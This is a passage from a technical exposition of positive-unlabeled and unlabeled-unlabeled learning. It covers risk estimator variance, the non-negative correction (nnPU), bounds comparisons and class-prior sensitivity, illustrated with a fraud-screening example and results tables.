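An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) lists high variance and values below zero among this estimator's practical weaknesses. In the fraud screen, each known fraud that the screen misses raises the estimate by 2π/400 = 0.001, because it counts once as a missed fraud and again by reducing the amount subtracted. Each flagged payment in the pool raises the estimate by 1/10,000 = 0.0001. The standard deviation is √(400 × 0.85 × 0.15) = 7.1 for the number of frauds caught in a sample of 400, and √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 43 for the number of payments flagged in a pool of 10,000.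 The frauds therefore contribute a standard deviation of 0.0071 to the estimate, and the pool contributes 0.0043.

The two samples are independent, so their variances add up:

Var = 4π² t(1 − t)/n_p + q(1 − q)/n_u = 0.000051 + 0.000019 = 0.000070,

where n_p is the number of known positives and n_u the number of unlabeled cases. The standard deviation is 0.0084. A sample average over randomly chosen labeled payments has a variance of 0.11 × 0.89/n, which reaches the same value at about 1,400 labels.

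| Known frauds | Unlabeled payments | Standard deviation | Random labels needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0149 | 440 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 0.0154 | 410 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 0.0084 | 1,400 |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0.0073 | 1,850 |
| 400 | unlimited | 0.0071 | 1,920 |
| 1,600 | 10,000 | 0.0056 | 3,110 |

More unlabeled payments soon stop helping. Ten times as many lower the standard deviation only from 0.0084 to 0.0073, and no number of them can bring it below 0.0071, because the estimate still depends on 400 frauds. Four times as many known frauds would do far more. The general rate shows the same limit. Kiryo and colleagues give the error in the false-alarm part of the estimate as shrinking in proportion to

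π/√n_p + 1/√n_u.

For the evaluator both terms are 0.01, and enlarging one sample leaves the other term where it was.

Finding 400 frauds by labeling payments at random would take about 2,000 labels, since one payment in five is a fraud. The average loss over those 2,000 would have a standard deviation of 0.0070, lower than the PU estimate's 0.0084, and would not depend on knowing the prior. So although the PU estimate matches the precision of 1,400 random labels, it saves the evaluator work only if she can get known frauds with less effort, for instance through customer complaints. If complaints favor some kinds of fraud, the estimate is biased however small its variance.

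### Adding some confirmed negatives

Suppose an audit gives the evaluator 1,000 payments confirmed as legitimate. She can now measure both error rates directly and weight them by the prior. The variance of this ordinary positive-negative estimate is

π² t(1 − t)/n_p + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/n_n = 0.000013 + 0.000058 = 0.000070,

where n_n is the number of known negatives. This happens to match the PU estimate, so for scoring this screen her 10,000 unlabeled payments are worth about 1,000 confirmed legitimate ones.

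Sakai, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification Based on Classification from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proposed a weighted average of the two estimates. Both are unbiased, so any fixed weighting is unbiased too, and the weight can be chosen to minimize the variance. For the evaluator, the best weight is close to one half. It lowers the standard deviation from 0.0084 to 0.0069, which matches the precision of labeling about 2,050 random examples. The gain is smaller than it would be for two independent estimates because both use the same 400 frauds. The best weight depends on the unknown error rates, so in practice she would have to estimate it.

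Sakai and colleagues proved that, with unlimited unlabeled data and the right weight, averaging the positive-negative and PU estimates gives a lower variance than the positive-negative estimate alone if the known negatives contribute more of that estimate's variance than the known positives. If the positives contribute more, the average should use the mirror image of the PU estimate instead, which is computed from known negatives and unlabeled cases. If the two contribute equally, neither average reduces the variance. Under a symmetric loss, averaging the PU estimate equally with its mirror image just gives the positive-negative estimate, because each unlabeled case counts half as a positive and half as a negative, which comes to a constant 0.5 whatever the classifier does.

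For ten years, it was unknown whether another combination would have lower variance. Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori (2026), in *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite*, considered every weighted sum of average losses whose expected value always equals the risk, and calculated the lowest possible variance when unlabeled data are unlimited. For symmetric losses, including the zero-one loss, the method of Sakai and colleagues already reaches this minimum, so no other sum of this kind can estimate the error rate with lower variance. For other losses, such as the logistic loss, a lower variance is possible. The reduction is greatest when the labeled sample is balanced and almost vanishes when one class supplies nearly all the variance. Hirose and colleagues also extended the method to more than two classes, and the training methods they built on it matched or outperformed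 existing ones.

### When unlabeled data beat known negatives

Researchers had noticed that classifiers trained on positive and unlabeled data were sometimes better than those trained on positive and negative data. This was surprising, since a confirmed negative carries more information than an unlabeled case, which could be positive or negative. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues set out to explain why this happens in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning* (2016).

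They studied the estimation error, the gap between the risk of the classifier that training picks and the lowest risk in the family of classifiers that it searches. Nobody can compute this gap without knowing the true risk, but statistical learning theory gives upper bounds on it that hold with high probability. Niu and colleagues derived bounds for both kinds of training by the same method. Apart from a shared factor, the bounds are

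positive-negative: π/√n_p + (1 − π)/√n_n,

positive-unlabeled: 2π/√n_p + 1/√n_u.

Subtracting π/√n_p from both shows that the PU bound is lower when

π/√n_p + 1/√n_u < (1 − π)/√n_n.

For the fraud data, the left side is 0.20/20 + 1/100 = 0.02. The right side is 0.80/√n_n, which is greater than 0.02 when there are fewer than 1,600 confirmed legitimate payments. With 2,500, ordinary training on positives and negatives has a lower bound than training on positives and unlabeled data, but this would reverse if the unlabeled pool grew beyond about 28,000 payments. With an unlimited pool, the break-even point is 6,400 confirmed legitimate payments. Above that, training on the negatives and the unlabeled data, without the positives, has the lowest bound. Niu and colleagues proved that with unlimited unlabeled data, one of the two methods that use it always has a lower bound than ordinary training,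 except at the exact break-even point.

Unlabeled data give the lower bound because they are plentiful while negatives are scarce, and because a low class prior leaves few frauds in the pool to correct for. A larger prior makes the correction larger and noisier. If the evaluator had as many confirmed legitimate payments as unlabeled payments, the condition could never hold. When the labeled cases are a random sample, with the classes in their natural proportions, the PU bound can be lower only if unlabeled cases outnumber known positives by more than about 23 to 1, and even then only for some priors. The evaluator's ratio is 25 to 1, but if her 400 frauds had come from a random sample with 1,600 legitimate payments, the two bounds would be equal.

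Niu and colleagues tested the condition on artificial points from two overlapping clouds, with 45 known positives, 5 known negatives and a prior of 0.5. The formula gives a break-even point of 45 unlabeled points for this setup. They trained each kind of classifier on 100 random samples for every size of unlabeled pool, and the error rates crossed at nearly the same pool size as the bounds. On nine standard data sets, with 25 positives and 5 negatives, the error of PU training fell as the pool grew, as the theory predicted. Training on negatives and unlabeled data did not improve in the same way, perhaps because 5 negatives were too few to learn from.

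The main objection comes from the paper's official reviews, which NeurIPS put online. One reviewer noted that comparing upper bounds assumes the bounds are tight, and another wrote that bounds of this type are usually loose, so nobody could safely conclude from them which training method is better. An error can be far below its bound, so the method with the lower bound can have the larger error. Scoring a fixed screen is a simpler task for which the exact variances are available, and they give much earlier break-even points. Known negatives overtake the 10,000 unlabeled payments at about 1,010, compared with 1,600 according to the training bounds, and overtake an unlimited pool at about 1,510, compared with 6,400. The reviewers also objected that the data sets were small, and one asked why the artificial data had 45 positives and only 5 negatives, an imbalance that makes the condition easier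 to meet.

An earlier and simpler guarantee has similar limits. Du Plessis and colleagues showed in 2014 that, with equal numbers of positive and unlabeled cases, their error bound is at most 2√2 times the bound for the same number of fully labeled cases. This result also compares upper bounds on error, not actual errors. Niu and colleagues added that evaluating the 2014 bound requires the labels of the unlabeled cases, so they had to derive their own.

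Their proof assumes that the prior is known, the loss is symmetric, and training finds the best classifier in the family. But symmetric losses make the objective non-convex, and the experiments found only local optima. Niu and colleagues did prove that minimizing the ramp-loss risk also minimizes the error rate, so the ramp loss is a safe substitute for it. The assumption that mattered most in the following years is that the classifier family's capacity to fit random labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. Linear classifiers with bounded weights meet this requirement, but the capacity of a family flexible enough to represent any function doesn't shrink at all, and the bounds become uninformative. In 2017, Kiryo and colleagues trained classifiers to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 positives with either 50 negatives or 59,900 unlabeled images. With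 a linear model, the unlabeled images gave the better classifier, as expected from this condition. With a neural network that had about 500 times as many parameters as there were labeled images, the unlabeled images gave the better classifier early in training but the worse one by the end.

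## 2017 to 2020: estimates that fall below zero

Kiryo and colleagues trained a network whose estimated risk fell below zero. They concluded that the positive-unlabeled (PU) risk estimator, though unbiased, is unsafe to minimize with a flexible model, and they proposed a corrected version.

### Why training breaks an unbiased estimate

The estimator calculates false alarms by subtraction, which for the fraud screen gives 0.25 − 0.17 = 0.08. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.0056, so sampling error will practically never push it below zero. The subtraction works because the 400 known frauds are typical of the frauds in the pool, so the screen catches about the same share of both.

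Training breaks this link, because a flexible model can learn to recognize the 400 known frauds individually. Take a network that flags exactly those 400 payments and passes everything else. It misses no known fraud and flags nothing in the pool, so its estimated risk is

0.20 × 0 − 0.20 × 1 + 0 = −0.20.

On new payments the network flags nothing, so it misses every fraud and its true risk is 0.20. No other classifier can have a lower estimate under the zero-one loss, and a perfect screen's estimate would be about 0. Minimizing the estimate would therefore select the useless network over the perfect screen. The estimator is still unbiased in the sense defined earlier. If the evaluator scored the same network on 400 fresh frauds, she would get 0.20, its true risk.

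Memorization also makes the training error misleading for a classifier with ordinary labels, but that error cannot fall below zero. The estimate here can, and with some losses it has no lower limit. Under the logistic loss, each known fraud contributes the negative of its score. If a network gives the known frauds a score of 50 and the pool very low scores, the estimated risk is about −0.20 × 50 = −10.

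Kiryo and colleagues used even and odd digits from the standard MNIST collection, with a class prior of about one half, so each of the 100 known positives counted as much in the estimate as 599 of the 59,900 unlabeled images. The network's estimated risk fell faster than the training risk of the same network trained on positives and negatives. But the linear model never drove the false-alarm part of the estimate below zero, and did not overfit.

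### The non-negative estimator

The negatives' contribution to the true risk cannot be below zero, so Kiryo and colleagues cut off its estimate there. In the notation of the three-term formula, with sample averages marked by hats,

R̃(h) = π Ê₊[ℓ(h(X), +1)] + max{0, Ê_U[ℓ(h(X), −1)] − π Ê₊[ℓ(h(X), −1)]}.

This is the non-negative estimator, or nnPU. For the fraud screen it gives 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11, as before. For the network that memorized the 400 frauds it gives 0 instead of −0.20.

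The new estimator still gives the memorizing network a risk of zero, the lowest value it can take, although the network's true risk is 0.20. Cutting the estimate off at zero only removes the reward for pushing it lower. Whether training ends up with such a network depends on what the training procedure does once the estimate reaches zero.

### The training procedure

Large networks learn from small batches of data, one batch at a time. The procedure of Kiryo and colleagues goes as follows.

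1. Shuffle the known positives and the unlabeled cases, and split both into the same number of batches.
2. For each batch, calculate r, the average loss of the unlabeled cases when treated as negatives, minus π times the average loss of the known positives when treated as negatives. This is the batch's estimate of the negatives' contribution to the risk.
3. If r is at least −β, take an ordinary training step, which lowers the whole estimated risk of the batch.
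4. If r is below −β, take a step that raises r, with the usual step size multiplied by γ.

The last step reverses the usual training gradient to raise r. This lowers the scores of the known positives and raises those of the unlabeled cases, which shrinks the gap that memorization created between them. Simply clipping r at zero would not shrink the gap, because a constant has zero gradient, and training on the batch would only raise the scores of its known positives.

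The setting β allows for noise by controlling how far r can fall below zero before the procedure reverses. Suppose the evaluator splits her data into 100 batches, each with 4 known frauds and 100 unlabeled payments. Even for the fixed screen, whose false alarms actually amount to 0.08, about one batch in 20 will have a negative r by chance. With β = 0, the procedure reverses on all of these batches. With β at its maximum, π times the largest possible loss, the procedure never reverses and minimizes the original unbiased estimate.

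The setting γ, which lies between 0 and 1, scales the reverse step. At 0 the procedure skips the offending batch, and at 1 it reverses at full strength. The choice matters little with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the steps. Kiryo and colleagues used β = 0 and γ = 1 in all their experiments with the non-negative estimator.

Training in batches also changes the objective slightly. If one batch has r = 0.03 and another has r = −0.01, setting negative values to zero before averaging gives 0.015, while averaging first gives 0.01. The batchwise value is never lower, so training minimizes an upper bound on the non-negative estimate.

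Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, replaced both the cut and the reversal with an absolute value:

π Ê₊[ℓ(h(X), +1)] + |Ê_U[ℓ(h(X), −1)] − π Ê₊[ℓ(h(X), −1)]|.

A negative value now adds to the risk, so ordinary training moves away from it without γ or a special procedure. When the value is negative and the loss is symmetric, as the sigmoid loss is, the two terms for the known positives add up to a constant, so a training step only raises the scores of the pool. Hammoudeh and Lowd found this version as accurate as nnPU or slightly more so. It also gives the memorizing network a risk of 0.20, which happens to be correct.

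Neither correction catches every bad network. If a network memorizes the 400 frauds and also flags 2,000 pool payments at random, the false-alarm part is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, and the original formula and both corrections give an estimated risk of 0. If it flags new payments at random at the same rate, its true risk is 0.32. So although a negative estimate proves that something has gone wrong, a network can be bad without producing one.

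### Bias, consistency and squared error

The cut can only raise the estimate, so for a fixed classifier the non-negative estimator is too high on average. Kiryo and colleagues proved that this bias is positive exactly when the false-alarm part has some chance of coming out negative, and that the chance is at most

exp(−2(α/C)² / (π²/n_p + 1/n_u)),

where C is the largest possible loss and α is a lower limit on the negatives' contribution to the risk. (Their paper defines α as a limit on the average loss of the negatives, without the factor 1 − π, but the proof needs that factor.) For the fraud screen, with α = 0.08 and C = 1, this is exp(−64), or about 10⁻²⁸. The bias is at most πC times the same number.

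The bias is easier to see with a better screen, which catches 85% of frauds but flags only 0.5% of legitimate payments. Its false alarms contribute 0.004 to a risk of 0.034, so sampling noise often pushes the estimate of their contribution below zero. The table uses a normal approximation.

| Known frauds | Unlabeled payments | Standard deviation of the unbiased estimate | Chance of a negative false-alarm part | Bias after the cut |
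|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.0162 | 35% | 0.0025 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 0.0081 | 22% | 0.0007 |
| 1,600 | 40,000 | 0.0040 | 6% | 0.00007 |
| 6,400 | 160,000 | 0.0020 | 0.1% | less than 0.000001 |

Each row has four times as much data as the one above. The random error halves each time, while the bias falls by a factor of about 4, then 9, then more than 100. Because the bias decays exponentially, it soon becomes negligible beside the random error. The non-negative estimator is therefore consistent, and its error shrinks in proportion to π/√n_p + 1/√n_u, which is the same rate as the unbiased estimator's and the fastest possible by the central limit theorem.

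Kiryo and colleagues proved that the cut, although it biases the estimate, lowers its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true risk) under four conditions. The false-alarm part must have some chance of being negative, the loss must be symmetric, and the negatives must contribute at least some α > 0 to the true risk. The pool must also be so much larger than the positive sample that, whenever the cut applies, the pool's average loss is no more than 2α below its true value.

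Under these conditions a negative false-alarm part comes mainly from an unlucky positive sample, in which the screen catches an unusually large share of the known frauds. The same sample also makes the missed-fraud part too low, so even after the cut the estimate remains too low by at least the amount the cut added. For example, if the cut adds 0.01, the estimate was too low by at least 0.02 before it, and the squared error falls by at least 0.0003, three times the square of the amount added.

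For training, Kiryo and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap between the chosen classifier's risk and the lowest risk in its family. The terms for the family's flexibility are twice as large as in the bound for the unbiased estimator, a difference they attribute to the method of proof. Like the earlier bounds, this one is uninformative for a family that can fit anything, which is the case the correction is meant to handle. The evidence that nnPU trains better networks than the unbiased estimator is therefore only experimental.

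### Four data sets

Kiryo and colleagues compared deep networks trained on positives and negatives, on the unbiased PU estimate, and on the non-negative PU estimate. They used MNIST, the epsilon benchmark (400,000 cases with 2,000 numerical features), 20News (newsgroup posts sorted by topic) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs, with vehicles classified against animals). Every method used 1,000 known positives, and the PU methods also used the whole training set as unlabeled data.

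The number of known negatives was ((1 − π)/2π)² × 1,000, a quarter of the number at which, by Niu and colleagues' bounds, known negatives become as good as an unlimited unlabeled pool. The comparison therefore favored PU training by design. The fifth column of the table divides the left side of Niu and colleagues' condition, π/√n_p + 1/√n_u, by its right side, (1 − π)/√n_n. The theory favors unlabeled data when this ratio is below 1.

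| Data set | Class prior | Unlabeled cases | Known negatives (approximate) | Left side ÷ right side | nnPU against training on positives and negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.49 | 60,000 | 270 | 0.63 | better |
| epsilon | 0.50 | 400,000 | 250 | 0.55 | better |
| 20News | 0.44 | 11,314 | 400 | 0.84 | comparable |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 50,000 | 560 | 0.68 | better |

The unbiased estimator overfitted on all four data sets, while the non-negative one (nnPU) did not. nnPU beat ordinary training on every data set except 20News. This exception is expected from the condition, since 20News has the smallest pool and the ratio closest to 1.

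Kiryo and colleagues published these results as curves of average risk over 10 random samplings, with no table of final values. The curves support the ranking in the last column but don't show precisely how large any improvement is. They also trained with a deliberately wrong class prior, and a slightly high one sometimes gave a lower test risk.

### Two unlabeled samples and no labels

The subtraction behind the PU estimator needs two samples with different class proportions. In PU learning one of them contains only positives, but this isn't necessary. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* that two unlabeled samples are enough if their class priors differ and are known.

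Let sample A have class prior θ and sample B a smaller class prior θ′, with the same class-conditional distributions in both:

p_A(x) = θ p₊(x) + (1 − θ) p₋(x),

p_B(x) = θ′ p₊(x) + (1 − θ′) p₋(x).

These are two linear equations in two unknowns. Multiplying the first by 1 − θ′ and the second by 1 − θ, then subtracting, eliminates the negatives. Multiplying the second by θ and the first by θ′, then subtracting, eliminates the positives:

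(1 − θ′) p_A(x) − (1 − θ) p_B(x) = (θ − θ′) p₊(x),

θ p_B(x) − θ′ p_A(x) = (θ − θ′) p₋(x).

Dividing by θ − θ′ and putting the results into the risk for a test population with class prior π gives

R(h) = a E_A[ℓ(h(X), +1)] − c E_B[ℓ(h(X), +1)] + d E_B[ℓ(h(X), −1)] − b E_A[ℓ(h(X), −1)],

with the weights

a = (1 − θ′)π/(θ − θ′), c = (1 − θ)π/(θ − θ′),

d = θ(1 − π)/(θ − θ′), b = θ′(1 − π)/(θ − θ′).

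The first two terms are the positives' contribution to the risk, and the last two are the negatives'. Replacing the population averages with sample averages gives an unbiased estimate for any classifier fixed in advance. With θ = 1 and θ′ = 0 this is the ordinary estimate from labeled data, and with θ = 1 and θ′ = π it is the PU risk estimator. Values in between cover mislabeled data, where the sample marked positive contains some negatives and the sample marked negative contains some positives.

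Suppose the fraud evaluator loses her list of known frauds but knows that 30% of payments through one sales channel are fraudulent and 10% through another. She can then calculate the screen's error rates without any labeled payments. The screen flags 32.5% of the first group and 17.5% of the second, so its true positive rate is (0.9 × 0.325 − 0.7 × 0.175)/0.2 = 0.85 and its false positive rate is (0.3 × 0.175 − 0.1 × 0.325)/0.2 = 0.10. For her usual population, with 20% fraud, the risk is 0.11. With 10,000 payments from each channel, the risk estimate has a standard deviation of 0.0094, compared with 0.0084 using her 400 known frauds and one unlabeled pool.

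The two sample priors have to be well apart, because every weight has θ − θ′ in its denominator. For a test prior of 0.5, sample priors of 0.6 and 0.4 give a = d = 1.5 and b = c = 1.0. With sample priors of 0.52 and 0.48, the weights rise to 6.5 and 6.0, so the estimate is a small difference between large numbers. If the evaluator's two channels had 21% and 19% fraud, the standard deviation of her estimate would be about 0.098, nearly as large as the risk.

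### Why one unlabeled sample is not enough

Lu and colleagues also proved that a single unlabeled sample does not suffice, even when its class prior θ and the test prior π are both known. They asked whether fixed numbers a and b could exist such that, for every classifier h,

R(h) = E[a ℓ(h(X), +1) + b ℓ(h(X), −1)],

where the average is over the unlabeled population. Assume the zero-one loss and two classes that share no inputs. Three classifiers are enough to rule this out.

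A classifier that flags everything is wrong on all negatives, so its risk is 1 − π. The right side of the equation is b for this classifier, so b = 1 − π. A classifier that flags nothing has risk π, and the right side is a, so a = π. A perfect classifier has risk 0. It flags the positives, a share θ of the sample, each of which contributes b, and passes the rest, each of which contributes a. The equation therefore requires

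θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π = 0.

Neither term can be negative, so both must be zero, which happens only if the population has a single class. For the fraud pool, with both priors at 0.20, the formula would assign a risk of 0.32 to a perfect screen. The proof extends to bounded surrogate losses such as the sigmoid.

Any estimate that uses only the unlabeled pool and the class prior faces the same obstacle. If 2,000 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a screen that flags 2,000 payments has a risk of 0 when it flags exactly the fraudulent ones and 0.40 when it flags only legitimate ones. The pool and the class prior are the same in both cases.

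### Training on two unlabeled samples

Lu and colleagues trained deep networks on two unlabeled samples and compared them with networks trained on ordinary labels. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The table gives test errors in percent.

| Data set | All labels | 10% of the labels | No labels, priors 0.9 and 0.1 | No labels, priors 0.8 and 0.2 |
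|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.44 | 3.56 | 2.37 | 2.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.90 | 4.76 | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| SVHN | 2.08 | 4.28 | 2.69 | 3.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.26 | 12.53 | 10.97 | 11.64 |

The two unlabeled samples gave a lower average error than a tenth of the labels in every case, though on SVHN with the closer priors the difference was not statistically significant.

Lu and colleagues also reported that misstating the sample priors by up to 20% made little difference. On MNIST with true priors of 0.7 and 0.3, the error stayed between 4.19% and 4.25%. But this test could hardly have revealed a problem, because they used a symmetric loss and the test prior for MNIST was 0.49. With a symmetric loss and a test prior of exactly 0.5, the two samples get equal weights whatever priors one assumes for them, so a wrong prior rescales the objective without changing which classifier minimizes it. A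 wrong prior can still distort an estimate of the risk. If 28% of the payments in the evaluator's first channel were fraudulent and she assumed 30%, she would calculate a risk of 0.13 instead of 0.11.

The same group then encountered the failure that Kiryo and colleagues had found. In *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that their networks' test error began to rise at about the time the estimated risk went negative. This happened with two data sets, several models and two losses. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not help.

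Negative estimates are a greater danger with two unlabeled samples, because the formula subtracts two terms instead of one. A network that memorizes which sample each case came from can label all of A positive and all of B negative. Its estimated risk under the zero-one loss is then −(b + c), which is −2 for priors of 0.6 and 0.4 and −12 for priors of 0.52 and 0.48. With PU data and a class prior of 0.5, the estimate cannot fall below −0.5.

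Lu and colleagues corrected the positives' and negatives' contributions separately, passing each through a function that leaves non-negative values unchanged and maps negative values to non-negative ones. Cutting off at zero and taking the absolute value both do this. Their own function multiplies negative values by an adjustable negative number, so it can penalize impossible estimates more or less strongly than the absolute value does. They proved that any such correction is consistent at the usual rate and has a bias that shrinks exponentially. The table gives test accuracy on MNIST in percent, averaged over five runs.

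| Sample priors | Linear model, no correction | Deep network, no correction | Deep, cut at zero | Deep, absolute value | Deep, adjustable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 89.76 | 78.01 | 95.15 | 95.19 | 95.21 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 89.26 | 64.74 | 93.01 | 91.69 | 93.29 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 87.15 | 53.34 | 88.11 | 78.54 | 90.34 |

With the closest priors, the uncorrected deep network was barely better than chance and far worse than a linear model. The best correction brought it to 90.34%. The choice of correction also mattered most in this setting, where the absolute value scored about 12 points lower than the adjustable penalty.

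These are accuracies after 200 passes through the data. At its best during training, the uncorrected network reached about 91%, roughly the same as the corrected network's best. So the correction mainly prevents a collapse. Stopping training before the collapse would also have worked, and the unbiased estimate can help with that if it is calculated on unlabeled samples that the network has not trained on. With 5,000 held-out cases from each sample and these priors, the estimate's standard deviation would be about 0.025, small enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 91% to 53%.

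The uncorrected results also look much worse than those of the year before, when a five-layer network trained on samples with priors of 0.8 and 0.2 had an error of 2.55%. That network used the sigmoid loss and plain stochastic gradient descent, while the later network used Adam and the logistic loss, which has no upper limit. These training choices probably explain much of the gap.

Lu, Lei and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to any number of unlabeled datasets in *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification*. They train a network to predict which dataset a case came from, then convert its outputs into class predictions.

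### The same failure in 2026

Any method that recovers a risk by subtraction can run into the same trouble. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries*, considered annotators who do not name the class of an image but answer whether it belongs to a random group of m classes. A group with the answer "yes" contains the true class and m − 1 wrong ones, while a group with the answer "no" contains only wrong ones. Averaging the loss over the classes in each group, the risk is

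m × (average for "yes" groups) − (m − 1) × (average for "no" groups).

With groups of five classes, a perfect classifier under the zero-one loss is wrong about four of the five classes in every "yes" group and all five in every "no" group. Its risk is therefore 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 1 = 0. If the training loss has no upper limit, a network can make the "no" average very large and push the estimated risk below zero. Su and colleagues tried two corrections to the estimate, cutting it off at zero and taking its absolute value, and both made training more stable. Their experiments simulated the annotators' answers exactly as the theory assumes, so they do not cover annotators who make mistakes.

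### When the test data have shifted

All these estimates assume that each class has the same distribution in the samples as in the test population. But fraudsters change their methods, so last year's frauds may not resemble this year's. Hammoudeh and Lowd dropped the assumption for the positives and kept it for the negatives. Evaluating a fraud classifier with their method would require last year's known frauds, an unlabeled pool from each year, and the class prior of each pool.

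The method first trains a classifier on the old frauds and the old pool to estimate the probability that each old payment is legitimate. Weighting the old payments by these probabilities produces a substitute sample of legitimate payments, which still represents today's legitimate payments. Subtracting the legitimate payments from the new pool leaves the new frauds. Suppose the screen has a false positive rate of 0.10 on the substitute sample and flags 22% of a new pool in which 20% of payments are fraudulent. False alarms make up 8% of the pool, so the other 14% that the screen flags are frauds. It misses the remaining 6%, and its risk is 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14.

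Errors in the first classifier carry over into the second step, so Hammoudeh and Lowd also derived a single-step estimator. If both classes change arbitrarily, no method can succeed without more data or further assumptions.

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, allow both classes to change, which requires more data. They use two large unlabeled samples from the training population and two small ones from the test population, and the two samples in each pair have different class priors. From these four samples they estimate a weight for every combination of input and label, equal to its probability density in the test population divided by its density in the training population. The weighted loss on the training samples then estimates the risk on the test population. Training minimizes a mixture of this estimate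 and a direct one from the small test samples, with the absolute-value correction to stop the estimates from going negative.

The method does not require the user to decide whether the change is covariate shift, label shift or something else, and Kumagai and colleagues found it effective in experiments on real data. It needs five class priors, one for each of the four samples and one for the test population, which they assume are known.

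## 2015 to 2023: estimating the share of positives

So far the fraud evaluator has assumed a class prior of 0.20. She cannot find the share of frauds by counting, and her risk estimate depends directly on the figure she uses.

### What a wrong prior costs

Collecting the terms that contain π turns the PU risk estimate into

R = q − π(2t − 1),

which for the screen is 0.25 − 0.70π. Adding 0.01 to the prior lowers the estimated risk by 0.007.

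| Assumed prior | Missed frauds | False alarms | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.024 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| 0.20 (true) | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| 0.24 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.082 |
| 0.30 | 0.045 | −0.005 | 0.040 |

In the last row the negative-class part falls below zero, and the non-negative estimator would return 0.045, still less than half the true risk.

The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.0084 from sampling alone. An error of 0.012 in the prior shifts the estimate by the same amount, and collecting more frauds and payments does not reduce that shift. Labeling about 1,100 random payments would estimate the prior with a standard deviation of 0.012. But the same labels would measure the screen's risk directly, with a standard deviation of 0.0094, so the PU estimate is only worthwhile if the prior comes from a source that costs less than this labeling.

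Because of the factor 2t − 1, the estimate is most sensitive to the prior for the best classifiers. The prior cancels out for a screen that catches half of all frauds, but for a perfect screen, an error in the prior changes the estimate by the same amount. Such an error can reverse the ranking of two screens. A second screen that catches 90% of frauds and flags 12% of legitimate payments has a risk of 0.116, slightly worse than the first, but its estimated risk is lower than the first's whenever the assumed prior is above 0.26.

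### Training with a wrong prior

Training with a wrong prior shifts the threshold at which the classifier flags a payment. If the evaluator enters π′ when the true prior is π, the trained classifier flags a payment when π′/π times its true probability of fraud exceeds one half.

In the earlier example, the pool has 1,000 clear payments (all frauds), 1,800 mixed ones (1,000 of them frauds) and 7,200 ordinary ones (all legitimate). A mixed payment is a fraud with probability 0.56. A prior 20% too low reduces the estimate of this probability to 0.44, so the classifier passes the mixed payments and its risk rises from 0.08 to 0.10. A prior 20% too high raises the estimate to 0.67, and the decision stays right. The estimate for ordinary payments stays at 0 because an error in the prior only multiplies it. Overstating the prior can therefore cause wrong decisions only on doubtful payments that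 are probably legitimate. Understating it can cause wrong decisions even on payments that are certain to be frauds, and if the prior is below half its true value, the classifier passes every payment.

Kiryo and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong prior by training networks on their four data sets with priors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 times the true value. On MNIST the true prior did best, and understating it hurt more than overstating it. On epsilon, the true prior and both higher ones gave similar results, with 1.1 slightly ahead. On 20News 1.1 did best, followed by 1.0 and then 1.2, and on CIFAR-10 1.2 did best.

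The rescaling argument explains why a high prior does little harm, but not why it sometimes helps. Kiryo and colleagues attribute the improvement to a further reduction in the overfitting seen with the unbiased estimator. A larger prior subtracts more from the false-alarm part, so that part falls below zero sooner and training starts reversing sooner.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Unbiased Risk Estimator for Learning with Augmented Classes*, found the same asymmetry over a much wider range. Their classifiers must sort cases into known classes and reject cases from classes absent in training, so the prior that matters is the share of known classes in the test data. On MNIST they varied both the true share and the assumed share from 0.1 to 0.9. A wrong share clearly lowered performance, but a share that was too large was "much more benign" than one that was too small. The rescaling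 argument predicts this when most digits are easy to recognize. If known classes make up 90% of the data and the assumed share is 40%, even a clear example of a known digit gets an estimated probability of only 0.44 of being known, and the classifier rejects it. If the assumed share is too large, a clear example of a new class still gets a probability of 0 of being known, so the classifier correctly rejects it.

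Overstating the prior is a milder error than understating it in training, but in evaluation it makes any classifier that catches more than half of the positives look better than it is.

### Why the prior cannot be tuned

Developers often choose a setting by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest estimated risk. Choosing the prior π this way always favors the largest value, because the estimate falls as π rises. In *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed that the search ends at a prior of 1 and a classifier that labels everything positive. This classifier misses no known positive, and its estimated risk is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. Scoring on held-out data doesn't prevent this outcome unless the data include some known negatives. Cutting the estimate off at zero doesn't prevent it either.

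Chen and colleagues proposed training without a prior. For a model Φ that gives each case a probability of being positive, they minimize

log E_U[Φ(X)] − E₊[log Φ(X)].

This loss is lower when the known positives get high probabilities and the cases across the pool get low ones. Minimizing it gives the right probabilities up to an unknown constant factor, since doubling every probability leaves the loss unchanged. Requiring the largest probability to be 1 fixes the factor, but assumes that some cases are certainly positive.

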